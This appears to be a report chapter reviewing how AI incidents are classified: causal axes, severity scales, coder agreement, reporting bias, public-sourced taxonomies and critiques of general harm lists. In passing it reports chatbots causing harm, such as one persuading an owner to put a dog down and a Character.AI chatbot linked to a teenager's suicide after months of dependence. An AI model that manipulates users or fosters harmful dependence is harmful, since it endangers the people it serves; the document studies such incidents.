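Some taxonomies record the cause, the victim or the severity of an incident as well as the type of harm. If a patient takes a wrong dose, for example, a hospital also needs to know whether the software or a nurse made the mistake, and how badly it hurt the patient. Researchers apply these taxonomies to news stories and other reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates schemes for classifying why an incident occurred from schemes for classifying the harm it caused. The AI Incident Database hosts several of both kinds, so one event can appear there under more than one classification.

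### The causal axes of the AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues classify the cause of each risk by assigning it one level on each of three axes. They could do this for 1,480 of their 1,725 risks.

| Axis | Level | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: a person's decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
| | AI: an AI system's decision or action causes it | 42% |
| | Other: human-AI interaction causes it, or the cause is unclear | 21% |
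| Intent | Intentional: an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional: an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other: unclear | About 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment | 13% |
| | After deployment | 62% |
| | Other: both, or unclear | 25% |

"Intentional" here includes harm that is expected but isn't the goal. A company that replaces its translators with software expects them to lose their jobs, so the loss counts as intentional even if the company only wants to save money.

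Many societal-context harms arise because a person acts on what an AI system produces, and these belong under the "Other" level of the entity axis. But that level also includes risks with no stated cause, so the 21% doesn't show how often people and AI systems cause harm together.

These percentages describe what authors have written about. The tracker in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* applies the same axes to about 1,600 reported events from the AI Incident Database. In its data, at most a few percent of incidents in any year arose before deployment. This is weak evidence that development is safe, because companies have little reason to publicise problems they find while building a system. The share of incidents that were intentional and the share that humans caused both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, systems that generate images, voices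 or video grew to account for about half of reported incidents.

### Rating severity

The tracker also rates how serious each incident was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm and five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the types are based on Hoffmann and Frase's framework and include physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model assigns the ratings based on reports of the incident.

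*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses tracker data with the ten original types. Each type has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident information, which makes 30 ratings per incident. The paper treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so averages can mislead. For example, if the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, one catastrophic incident and four negligible ones average 1.8, which looks less severe than the 2.0 average of five incidents at level 2.

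"Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so counting every rated incident as a case of physical harm would include incidents in which nobody was hurt.

An older scale in the AI Incident Database defines "severe" to include cases in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A near miss can therefore get the same rating as a death, so the number of severe incidents doesn't show how many people died.

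### What Li and colleagues found in 499 incidents

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it gathers reports automatically and defines incidents more broadly. For each incident they recorded the kind of output, up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every *failure mode*, meaning a technical or human fault that contributed to the harm. If an incident had more than two harms, they recorded the two most severe.

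Their final taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories.

| Category | Times coded | Most frequent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdened ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
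| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion; cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution; excessive energy use (1 each) |

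Of the 178 entries under "Autonomy", 69 concern copyright, other intellectual property or rights over one's own likeness, although the name suggests freedom to make one's own decisions. Solaiman and colleagues put intellectual property under labour and creativity, so an analyst can't compare the two schemes by category name alone.

Li and colleagues sorted the 14 failure modes by the stage at which they arise.

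| Stage | Total | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor training data (25); resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); failure to meet users' expectations (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19); failed safety features (13); failed common sense (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6); poor information about the system's limits (3) |
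| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23); contested use (7) |

The individual figures for three of the stages add up to more than the stage total, apparently because the total counts an incident only once even if it had two failures at that stage. If so, about 60% of incidents involved a failure in how people used the system. Malicious use alone appeared in about 40%.

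The other failures of use are less obvious. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use" means using AI where people expect human work, as when a publisher puts a generated picture on a book cover without saying so. "Improper use" means failing to check outputs in work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards. In "contested use", it is unclear whether AI was used, so a teacher may wrongly accuse a student of cheating.

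The common failures varied with the kind of output. Hallucination was a common failure in the 219 incidents involving text systems. Malicious use was the most common failure for images, video, audio and mixed outputs. Many of those incidents involved deepfakes, such as an executive's cloned voice ordering a payment or a pornographic picture of a classmate.

#### Who was harmed

Most incidents harmed third parties, whom Li and colleagues divide into individuals, organisations, communities and society as a whole. In all but one case, autonomy harms fell on individuals or organisations other than the user. Reputational harm was the only category that tended to fall on the people and companies that used or built the system. The earlier study of 639 incidents with AI of all kinds found instead that most harm fell on the user.

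Li and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability. If a tool mostly harms its users, they have a reason to demand a safer one or stop using it. A fraudster who clones a voice gains from the tool, while the victim has no relationship with the company that made it and may have to sue. Hallucination was the failure most often associated with harm to users and developers, whereas malicious, undisclosed or unwelcome use was most often associated with harm to third parties. Reducing hallucinations may therefore help a developer's customers much more than it helps the people shown in deepfakes.

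The finding depends partly on what counts as a victim. In this scheme, a political deepfake harms "society" even if few people saw it. The finding also depends on which incidents journalists hear about. A forged video of a politician is public from the start, but someone who follows bad advice at home may never tell anyone.

#### Overburdened ecosystems

Li and colleagues added one harm to earlier taxonomies, "overburdening ecosystems", which they define as using generative AI to pollute a space meant for human productivity or creativity, such as a job application portal or a magazine's submission portal. They recorded it 26 times.

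Suppose an editor spends ten minutes on each of 300 stories a month, or 50 hours in total. If 600 machine-written stories also arrive, the work takes 150 hours. If none of the extra stories is false, offensive or stolen, testing the model's outputs one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The burden that machine-written stories place on editors differs from pollution of the information ecosystem, which Li and colleagues recorded ten times. The worry with pollution is that people will read and believe poor material, but an editor may reject every machine-written story and still lose 100 hours. The burden also differs from the gradual loss of human creativity that earlier taxonomies describe, because the extra work begins as soon as the stories arrive. It builds up over many submissions, but journalists have an event to report when a magazine closes its submissions portal.

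### Coding one incident

Li and Bickersteth, in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, apply the scheme to a lawyer in Colorado who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the motion. A coder works through the case like this:

1. The output was text.
2. The failure modes were hallucination, because ChatGPT invented the cases, and improper use, because the lawyer didn't check them.
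3. The harms were reputational and to human rights and civil liberties. The second category consists almost entirely of erosion of due process.
4. The victims were the lawyer, who used the system, and the lawyer's client, who did not.

On the Repository's causal axes, the harm was unintentional and occurred after deployment. The entity is harder to choose. "Other" fits best because the harm would not have occurred unless ChatGPT had invented the cases and the lawyer had filed them, though a coder could name either one as the cause.

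*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives each incident only one primary failure mode, the one most directly involved in the harm. In one of its examples, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The paper codes the failure as poor reliability, yet it describes the model's error as ordinary and attributes the severity to the procedure that followed, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before the police responded. A table of primary failures would show the model's error but not the lack of a required check.

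### From the responsible party to the affected one

A scheme can record several failures and victims without showing who did what to whom. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) addresses this by tracing "pathways" from the responsible party to the affected one in 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023. The incidents involve speech generators, which turn text into speech or make one person's voice sound like another's.

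The researchers classify affected parties by their exposure. A person may be the subject of the generated speech, interact with it, suffer because of it or be excluded from the technology. Responsible parties are either creators, who train a system, or deployers, who use an existing one. Either may intend harm or cause it while pursuing another goal. None of the 35 incidents involved a system created to do harm.

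| Pathway | Responsible party | Affected party |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train systems on voice actors' recordings | Companies seeking profit | Actors, who lose income |
| Synthetic voices make dead people speak | Broadcasters, companies or anonymous users | The dead person; distressed relatives |
| Cloned voices get past banks' voice checks | Fraudsters; companies that sell cloning without safeguards | Customers |
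| Fake recordings of politicians spread online | Anonymous users | The politician; the public |
| Synthetic voices make false emergency calls | Anonymous callers; police who act on the calls | Police whom the calls deceive; people whose homes they enter |

The last pathway, "swatting", shows why this approach is useful. The police are victims of a deception and may injure someone because of it. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a coder could record malicious use and an injured third party, but not the double role of the police.

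Some voice actors had signed contracts in 2005 or 2016 that allowed unlimited use of their recordings, before today's voice cloning existed. A coder who looked only for theft might find none, since the actors had agreed in writing. Hutiri and colleagues count the actors' lost income as a harm, along with the pressure and deception they described.

The taxonomy is less suitable for estimating how common each harm is. It is based on few incidents, and Hutiri and colleagues included some harms that they expected but had not observed. In the bank cases, journalists cloned their own voices to expose a weakness, so no customer lost money.

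### How often coders agree

Coders who follow the same instructions can still disagree. The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which two coders choose the same code, but they would agree on some of these by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved malicious use.

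| | Coder B: malicious | Coder B: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: malicious** | 30 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not malicious** | 10 | 50 |

The two coders agreed on 80 of the 100 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder chose "malicious" 40% of the time. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have chosen "malicious" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and "not malicious" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

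The correction for chance agreement matters when a harm is rare. Suppose two coders review 100 incidents. Both find job loss in one, each finds it in two that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 95. They agree on 96% of the incidents, but kappa is only about 0.31 because most of their agreement comes from incidents that obviously have nothing to do with jobs.

Published schemes report modest agreement. Some use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which classifies AI security incidents, gives an agreement index without a comparable threshold. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses a weighted kappa, which penalises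 a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 much more than one between levels 2 and 3.

| Scheme | Incidents compared | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | 150 | Harm categories: alpha 0.73; failure modes: alpha 0.67; worst-case flags: kappa 0.58 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | 5 | Index of 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71 |
| MIT incident tracker | 10 | Harm severity: weighted kappa 0.31; risk level under the EU AI Act: weighted kappa 0.56 |

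The severity result is the most worrying, because two experts with the same instructions and reports reached an agreement score of only 0.31. The sample was tiny, but severity ratings could influence which incidents a regulator investigates first. Coders of the child-related incidents had the most trouble distinguishing improper from malicious use, and breaches of social norms from failures to follow rules. The first distinction matters for Li and colleagues' main finding because their scheme also uses it.

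Li and colleagues don't report a kappa score for agreement between coders. Two of them trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. This can catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two other people would choose the same codes. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether outsiders can apply their categories reliably.

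Better instructions can help coders classify incidents more consistently. For *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, a working group compared its members' codes each week and revised definitions that had led to different answers. Hoffmann and Frase's scheme has two people classify each incident independently before a review, according to the AI Incident Database. However, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that such work can reduce variation between coders but not remove it, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experiences.

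#### Using a language model as the coder

In its June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also tested eight language models. The researchers compared the models' answers with the final answers the two experts agreed on after discussing their differences. Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the final answers on all five of the tracker's classifications at least as closely as the two experts had agreed with each other.

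That standard is lower than it seems, because a model can meet it and still do worse than either expert. Suppose two experts disagree on four of ten incidents, and each is judged right on two of those four. They agree with each other 60% of the time, but each matches the final answers 80% of the time. A model that matches 70% of the final answers falls between the two figures. The researchers also tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to revise them. They plan a larger study with separate incidents for testing.

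A model also needs the rules for borderline cases. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to classify how companies, courts and others responded to incidents. The researchers wrote such rules, including one that counted court-ordered damages as both a court action and compensation, but left them out of the classification prompt.

### What gets reported

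Even perfect agreement between coders wouldn't make the reported incidents representative. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Suppose chatbots mislead 10,000 patients and journalists report one case in a thousand, while fraudsters clone the voices of 100 executives and journalists report half the cases. A database built from news reports would contain ten chatbot cases and 50 voice-cloning cases, although the chatbot cases were 100 times as common.

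News-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. Li and colleagues expect sensational and familiar subjects, such as deepfakes, to be overrepresented. Secret use of AI at school or work is probably underrepresented. Malicious use can also go unrecorded, since attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks seldom make the news. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

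One event can also appear in many entries. Mengesha and colleagues counted three individual self-harm cases from 77 matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2025.

#### Unknown outcomes

Reports are often written before the outcome of an incident is known. In one of Li and colleagues' incidents, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The report didn't establish whether this was the wrong decision, so the researchers coded the incident as if the worst case had happened, in which the decision was wrong and the owner suffered significant harm.

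This keeps potentially serious cases in the data, but the counts then include some harms that may never have occurred. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* marks such cases with a worst-case flag so analysts can repeat a calculation without them. The flags are uncertain, since coders' agreement on them was only 0.58.

#### Why the counts can't establish cause

Li and colleagues warn that they generally can't infer causes from the reports, and they treat the links between failures and harms across their data as correlations. The cause may be fairly clear in a single incident, such as that of the Colorado lawyer who filed citations to cases ChatGPT had invented.

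The 56 incidents with hallucinations don't show how likely a hallucination is to hurt someone, because an incident database contains few cases in which nothing bad happened. Nobody recorded the hallucinations that users noticed and ignored. To estimate the probability of harm, researchers would need a sample of ordinary conversations, including harmless ones.

### Why job loss appears only once

Li and colleagues coded job loss, overreliance and addiction once each in 499 incidents. These counts can't be a good guide to how common the harms are, because employers had attributed more than 200,000 layoffs to AI by October 2026, and experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from chatbots.

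Incident databases record single events, so they miss most cumulative harms and most jobs that companies stop filling. Li and colleagues also chose not to guess at long-term effects. If a generator copied an artist's work, they could record the copyright violation but not the possible decline in the value of human art. They did code loss of creativity or critical thinking 19 times, so a cumulative harm can appear if a report describes an early sign of it.

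The coding scheme also partly hides overreliance. The lawyer in Colorado relied too much on ChatGPT, but Li and colleagues recorded this as improper use, which they class as a failure mode rather than a harm. An analyst who searched only the list of harms would miss all 23 cases coded this way.

A serious outcome can hide dependence in a similar way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The paper codes the harm as loss of life and the failure as overreliance or misleading human-like design. The case entered the public record because of the death, so another teenager could become just as dependent and never appear in a database.

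Li and colleagues note that their data probably misses some harms that may fall largely on users, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking. A complete count of victims might therefore include many more users, which could change the finding that most harm falls on third parties.

The tracker's severity scale has the same gap, since it rates individual incidents and does not capture labour displacement. For harms that are widespread, or too private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. They suggest starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. For job loss, a researcher could ask how many freelance illustrators whose clients had access to image generators lost at least half their commissions in a given year.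 Answering that would require invoices or a survey, but not news coverage of individual losses.

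## How far the taxonomies agree, and the case against them

Incident databases contain very few cases of overreliance or job loss, so whether a taxonomy includes these harms depends largely on the judgement of the people who wrote it. Slattery and colleagues broke 74 taxonomies and frameworks into 1,725 separate risks and sorted them with a single scheme, which made it possible to check how far those people agree.

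### What the AI Risk Repository counted

Their search produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising documents first. They stopped after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. The team kept 43. Experts and other readers later suggested 122 more, of which 31 qualified.

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one industry or one kind of harm. Their 74 documents could therefore include a general list with one line about jobs, but not a thorough study of AI and job loss.

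The researchers sorted the risks by starting with the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy and revising them to accommodate risks that didn't fit. The resulting seven domains and 24 subdomains cover 1,506 of the 1,725 risks. Six of the domains correspond closely to Weidinger and colleagues' areas. The seventh covers the safety and limitations of AI systems, including the risk that a system pursues goals that conflict with people's.

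| Subdomain | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |

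Authors agree more about the broad categories of harm than about what belongs in them. About 77% of the frameworks mention at least one socioeconomic or environmental harm, but no subdomain in that category appears in more than 44%. The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

Authors may omit a harm because it is outside their scope, so a low share doesn't mean that they reject it. Some of the 74 frameworks concern only catastrophic risks or hypothetical systems with general intelligence, and their authors had little reason to discuss illustrators. A high share can also overstate independent agreement. Three of the frameworks are successive versions by Weidinger and colleagues, so their view that overreliance is a harm counts three times towards the 33%.

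### Three schemes and how they overlap

Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy covers 21 risks of language models, drawn from expert workshops and earlier literature. The researchers group these risks into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

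Shelby and colleagues reviewed research on algorithmic systems of all kinds, including those that rank job applicants or approve loans. According to a summary by Hutiri and colleagues, their 2023 scheme has five themes:

- *representational harms*, which reinforce a social group's low standing
- *allocative harms*, which withhold opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups
- *quality-of-service harms*, which occur when a system fails more often for some groups
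- *interpersonal harms*, which damage relationships or affect individuals themselves
- *social system harms*, which affect society at large

Abercrombie and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy has nine categories, most of them named for what a harm damages. They are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.

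The Repository shows which of its subdomains the coders found in each of these schemes and in the 2023 scheme of Solaiman and colleagues, which separates base-system harms from societal ones. The coders found each of the four subdomains closest to overreliance and labour in some of the schemes but not in others.

| Subdomain | Weidinger | Shelby | Abercrombie | Solaiman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
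| Loss of human agency and autonomy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Devaluation of human effort | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the 24 subdomains, the coders found only three in all four schemes: unfair discrimination, concentration of power, and environmental harm. They found 17 in at least one scheme. Weidinger's and Shelby's schemes are the most alike, sharing 9 of the 14 subdomains that at least one of them covers. Abercrombie's and Solaiman's share only 6 of 16.

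Some of this disagreement comes from the coding. Solaiman and colleagues have a subcategory called "overreliance on outputs", but the coders recorded no overreliance in that framework. They may have counted it as loss of autonomy, because the subcategory belongs to "trustworthiness and autonomy" and they could assign each risk to only one category. Correcting this entry would barely change the 33%, but only one person coded each risk, and the other frameworks could contain similar cases.

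### Two cases in four schemes

Suppose an illustrator loses commissions because clients generate their own pictures, and a patient takes a harmful dose of a drug after following a chatbot's wrong advice. The table lists the closest category for each harm in each taxonomy.

| Scheme | Illustrator | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Misinformation harms |
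| Shelby and colleagues | Allocative harms, if the illustrator belongs to a marginalised group | Interpersonal harms, or quality-of-service harms if the chatbot serves the patient's group badly |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Financial and business | Physical |
| Solaiman and colleagues | Labour and creativity | Trustworthiness and autonomy |

Three of the schemes clearly treat the illustrator's loss as economic, but each groups it with something different. Weidinger and colleagues put it under the same heading as carbon emissions, Abercrombie and colleagues group it with money lost to fraud, and Solaiman and colleagues group it with copyright. Harm in any of these categories could therefore rise without any illustrator losing work.

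Shelby and colleagues' scheme fits the illustrator least well, because its allocative harms concern marginalised groups. If demand falls for all illustrators, nobody has withheld work from one group. The loss could count as a social system harm if it is large enough to affect society, but that category doesn't describe one illustrator's lost income. Hutiri and colleagues note that schemes for predictive AI, such as Shelby's, don't account for harms specific to generative AI.

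The schemes differ more on the patient's case because each covers a different part of it. Weidinger and colleagues' category covers the false advice, Solaiman and colleagues' covers the patient's reliance on it, and Abercrombie and colleagues' covers the injury. If a pharmacist notices the mistake before the patient takes the drug, there is no injury to record, but the advice is still false and the patient still trusted it. Shelby and colleagues' scheme also covers whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people like this patient, for example those who write in a minority language.

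Even within a single scheme, a patient harmed by AI medical advice may fit two subdomains. Slattery and colleagues' description of false information includes someone harmed by misleading advice about medical drugs, and their description of overreliance includes people who use AI inappropriately in a medical emergency. A coder who has to choose one subdomain could reasonably choose either.

Hutiri and colleagues attribute such difficulties to general taxonomies that don't state the reasons for their categories. Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 revision of their taxonomy, for instance, links impersonation to fraud, but people also clone voices to mock someone or influence an election. An analyst can avoid most of the problem by separately recording the output, the user's reliance on it, the resulting damage and the affected group. Someone else could then translate the record into any of the four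 schemes.

### Taxonomies built from the public's words

Experts wrote all four of these schemes, largely from research, workshops and reported cases. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, from October 2026, starts instead with Reddit posts. A language model searched 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it. The model listed the concepts in each post, merged those that meant the same thing, and organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Computing for the whole process cost about $3,500.

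The researchers then compared their taxonomy with the AI Risk Repository. It fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 subdomains, partly covered 8 and missed 3: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare of AI systems. Two of these are among the three subdomains that appear in all four expert schemes. The researchers found posts on the missing subjects, but too few to form a category. People can recognize bad tax advice from a chatbot, but few can trace a higher electricity bill or a company's political influence to a particular AI system.

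The label "fully covered" sometimes overstates the match. The researchers matched the Repository's overreliance subdomain mainly with the subcategory "AI Addiction, Dependency, and Over-reliance", which they define as compulsive use and emotional attachment. The patient who trusted one wrong answer would fit better under "factual hallucinations". The illustrator is easier to place, since another subcategory covers artists who lose income when a model imitates their style.

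The Reddit taxonomy describes everyday problems better than the expert schemes do. It separates four kinds of privacy harm, including the leak of a company's secrets and the use of personal data for training without consent. It also has subcategories for delivery drivers whose pay depends on an opaque algorithm and for sellers who exaggerate what their software can do. Employees complained that managers who didn't know what AI could do ordered them to use it and left them to correct its output.

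One subcategory covers grief when a company discontinues or alters an AI companion. It contains about 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, and more than half come from three forums. The number of posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. This timing is good evidence that the changes set off the complaints. The post count doesn't show how many users grieved, because one person can post several times and most users never post.

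Reddit posts also reveal harms that incident databases rarely record. Li and colleagues coded job loss and addiction only once each, while the Reddit data has about 24,000 posts on job displacement and 19,000 on addiction and dependency. Many of the job posts may express fear of losing a job rather than report a loss, so they can't replace employment data. But the posts do show that people often raise both subjects when a harm doesn't have to make the news to be counted.

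The model that selected the posts made many mistakes. In a check of 100 posts, 15 of the 50 it had kept were not about AI harm, and it had wrongly rejected one of the other 50. The researchers report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, but they measured this on a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts. In the full data, the model rejected about 5.2 million posts. If it was wrong about one in 50 of those, it missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80% of the total. This estimate depends on a single error, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

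Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and more educated than the general population. A taxonomy built from their posts is useful for finding overlooked harms, but the number of posts in a category is a poor guide to its importance. The largest category, with 45% of posts, is user frustration, and much of it concerns routine annoyances.

#### What people notice when asked

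*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (April 2026) tested people's awareness more directly. The researchers surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso, using 24 short scenarios that illustrated 12 of Li and colleagues' failure modes. In one, a student asks about a current event and Waso replies with long passages from a subscriber-only news article.

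Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in an output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that came from developers' earlier decisions, such as collecting data improperly. The Reddit posts about training data are consistent with this, because many of the people who wrote them had just discovered that a company was using their writing. People can object strongly to a practice once they know about it and still not recognise it from a chatbot's answer.

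The researchers left out the failure mode for resource demands because it seldom appears in a single interaction, so the survey could not show whether participants would notice environmental damage. They also found that specialists don't always agree on which failure mode a scenario illustrates. After consulting eight experts, they moved two scenarios to a different failure mode and accepted a second plausible one for four others.

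### The case against general lists

Adding the public's concerns makes a taxonomy more complete, but some critics think completeness is the wrong aim. In a short 2024 paper, *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues argue that general lists of societal impacts mislead evaluators about how harm happens.

Critics first object to how researchers organise the subject. Researchers have written separate taxonomies for language models, image generators, speech generators and AI agents, which makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and its developer look mainly responsible for assessing it. They could instead write one taxonomy for schools and another for hospitals. Because developers release products such as ChatGPT into many different settings, a general list of harms also tends to direct attention to whatever developers can test in the model itself.

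Berman and colleagues then make three claims about societal impacts:

- *They depend on context.* An impact appears only when a model becomes part of a larger system in a particular social setting. Predictions are therefore difficult and impossible to verify, and every taxonomy is incomplete.
- *Some of them are incommensurable*, which means that no common scale exists for weighing them. Better performance in an Indigenous language, for example, may conflict with the community's control of its own recordings. Some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about passing on cultural knowledge than about access to language technology.
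- *They involve power.* Whoever writes the list decides which concerns are legitimate, and those decisions become harder to challenge as the list becomes a standard. The critics compare this with cost-benefit analysis of environmental projects, which expresses the value of a landscape in money.

Berman and colleagues conclude that governance should come first. Affected communities, other stakeholders or governments would oversee a system's use and decide how to balance competing harms, using taxonomies as one source of information. Berman and colleagues don't explain how to set up this oversight, which they consider beyond the scope of their paper.

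### What the schemes can answer

#### Context

Narrower schemes largely meet the first claim. Hicks's classification of AI's legal mistakes and ISD's classification of flawed answers to voters are the kind Berman and colleagues ask for, since each begins with a setting and the mistakes that matter there. Hutiri and colleagues also add context by mapping pathways from the responsible party to the affected one.

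A general list of harms can't be used to predict how an AI tool will affect people in a particular setting. Trials of AI tutors, for example, found lower grades in Maryland and higher mathematics scores in Sierra Leone. A category for lost skills gives a headteacher a reason to test students without AI, but doesn't help the headteacher predict which result to expect.

However, researchers can verify some predictions about societal harm. One such prediction is overreliance on AI, which experiments have found among both members of the public and radiologists. If researchers treated every setting as unique, each hospital would have to discover overreliance for itself.

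#### Weighing unlike harms

Listing two harms together doesn't require anyone to weigh them against each other. The AI Risk Repository doesn't rate its entries, so a reader can't use it to calculate how much copyright infringement equals a given loss of public trust. The objection is stronger against efforts to rate harms. Slattery and colleagues want future researchers to assess severity and likelihood so that people can set priorities, and the MIT incident tracker already rates financial, physical and psychological harm on the same five levels.

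Such ratings are useful for comparing harms of the same kind. An election official can reasonably say that a chatbot that gives wrong deadlines in 10% of its answers is worse than one that does so in 2%. A comparison between a level 3 financial loss and a level 3 loss of privacy is much harder to defend, especially when different people suffer them.

But refusing to compare them doesn't remove the need to choose. A developer with money for one project must decide whether to collect more recordings of a minority language or first negotiate permission to use the ones it has. Berman and colleagues accept that someone has to make such decisions, but they object to leaving them to the developer. Adding a category to a taxonomy can't settle who should decide.

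#### Power

The evidence supports the critics' concern about who writes the taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues list the first author's institution for each of the 20 most-cited documents in their review. Seven of these authors worked at companies, including Google, DeepMind, ByteDance and Hugging Face, and none worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The review also excluded documents in languages other than English, which narrows the range of authors further.

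Company researchers do address power. Weidinger and colleagues, Shelby and colleagues, and Solaiman and colleagues all list its concentration as a harm. But a company can list that harm and still keep full control over which harms it tests for.

Taxonomies built from the public's words partly answer this claim, since they include the grief that AI companion users described, but they leave researchers in control. Researchers at Google designed the Reddit study, a Google model grouped the posts, and the people who wrote them had no say in the categories. Abercrombie and colleagues' plain language similarly helps people join a discussion but doesn't let them decide its outcome.

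#### Whether governance can come first

The governance-first proposal is most convincing where an affected group already has an institution that can speak for it. Māori communities have a data sovereignty network, Te Mana Raraunga, so a developer who wants to use recordings of their language can consult it before designing any evaluation.

This approach is harder to apply to graduates whom companies never hired, because they don't know they were affected and have no organisation to represent them. Representatives can also overlook harms, as the survey participants overlooked developers' use of data. An oversight body would need employment figures and some list of possible harms before it could decide what to investigate. Berman and colleagues accept that taxonomies can help identify the people affected by different impacts. With an expert list, such a body could know to look for a shortfall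 in entry-level jobs, but its members would still have to decide how much that loss matters compared with cheaper services for everyone else.

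## What is tested and reported, and what rules ask for

An oversight body can only weigh harms that somebody has measured. Developers usually publish test results in a model card or system card when they release a model. Buyers and regulators often rely on these reports instead of running their own tests. The reports cover some harms well but barely cover others.

### What developers report about base models

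Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. The researchers scored each report and source from 0 to 3 on each of Solaiman and colleagues' seven base-system categories. A score of 0 meant there was nothing on the category, 1 meant a vague statement, 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result.

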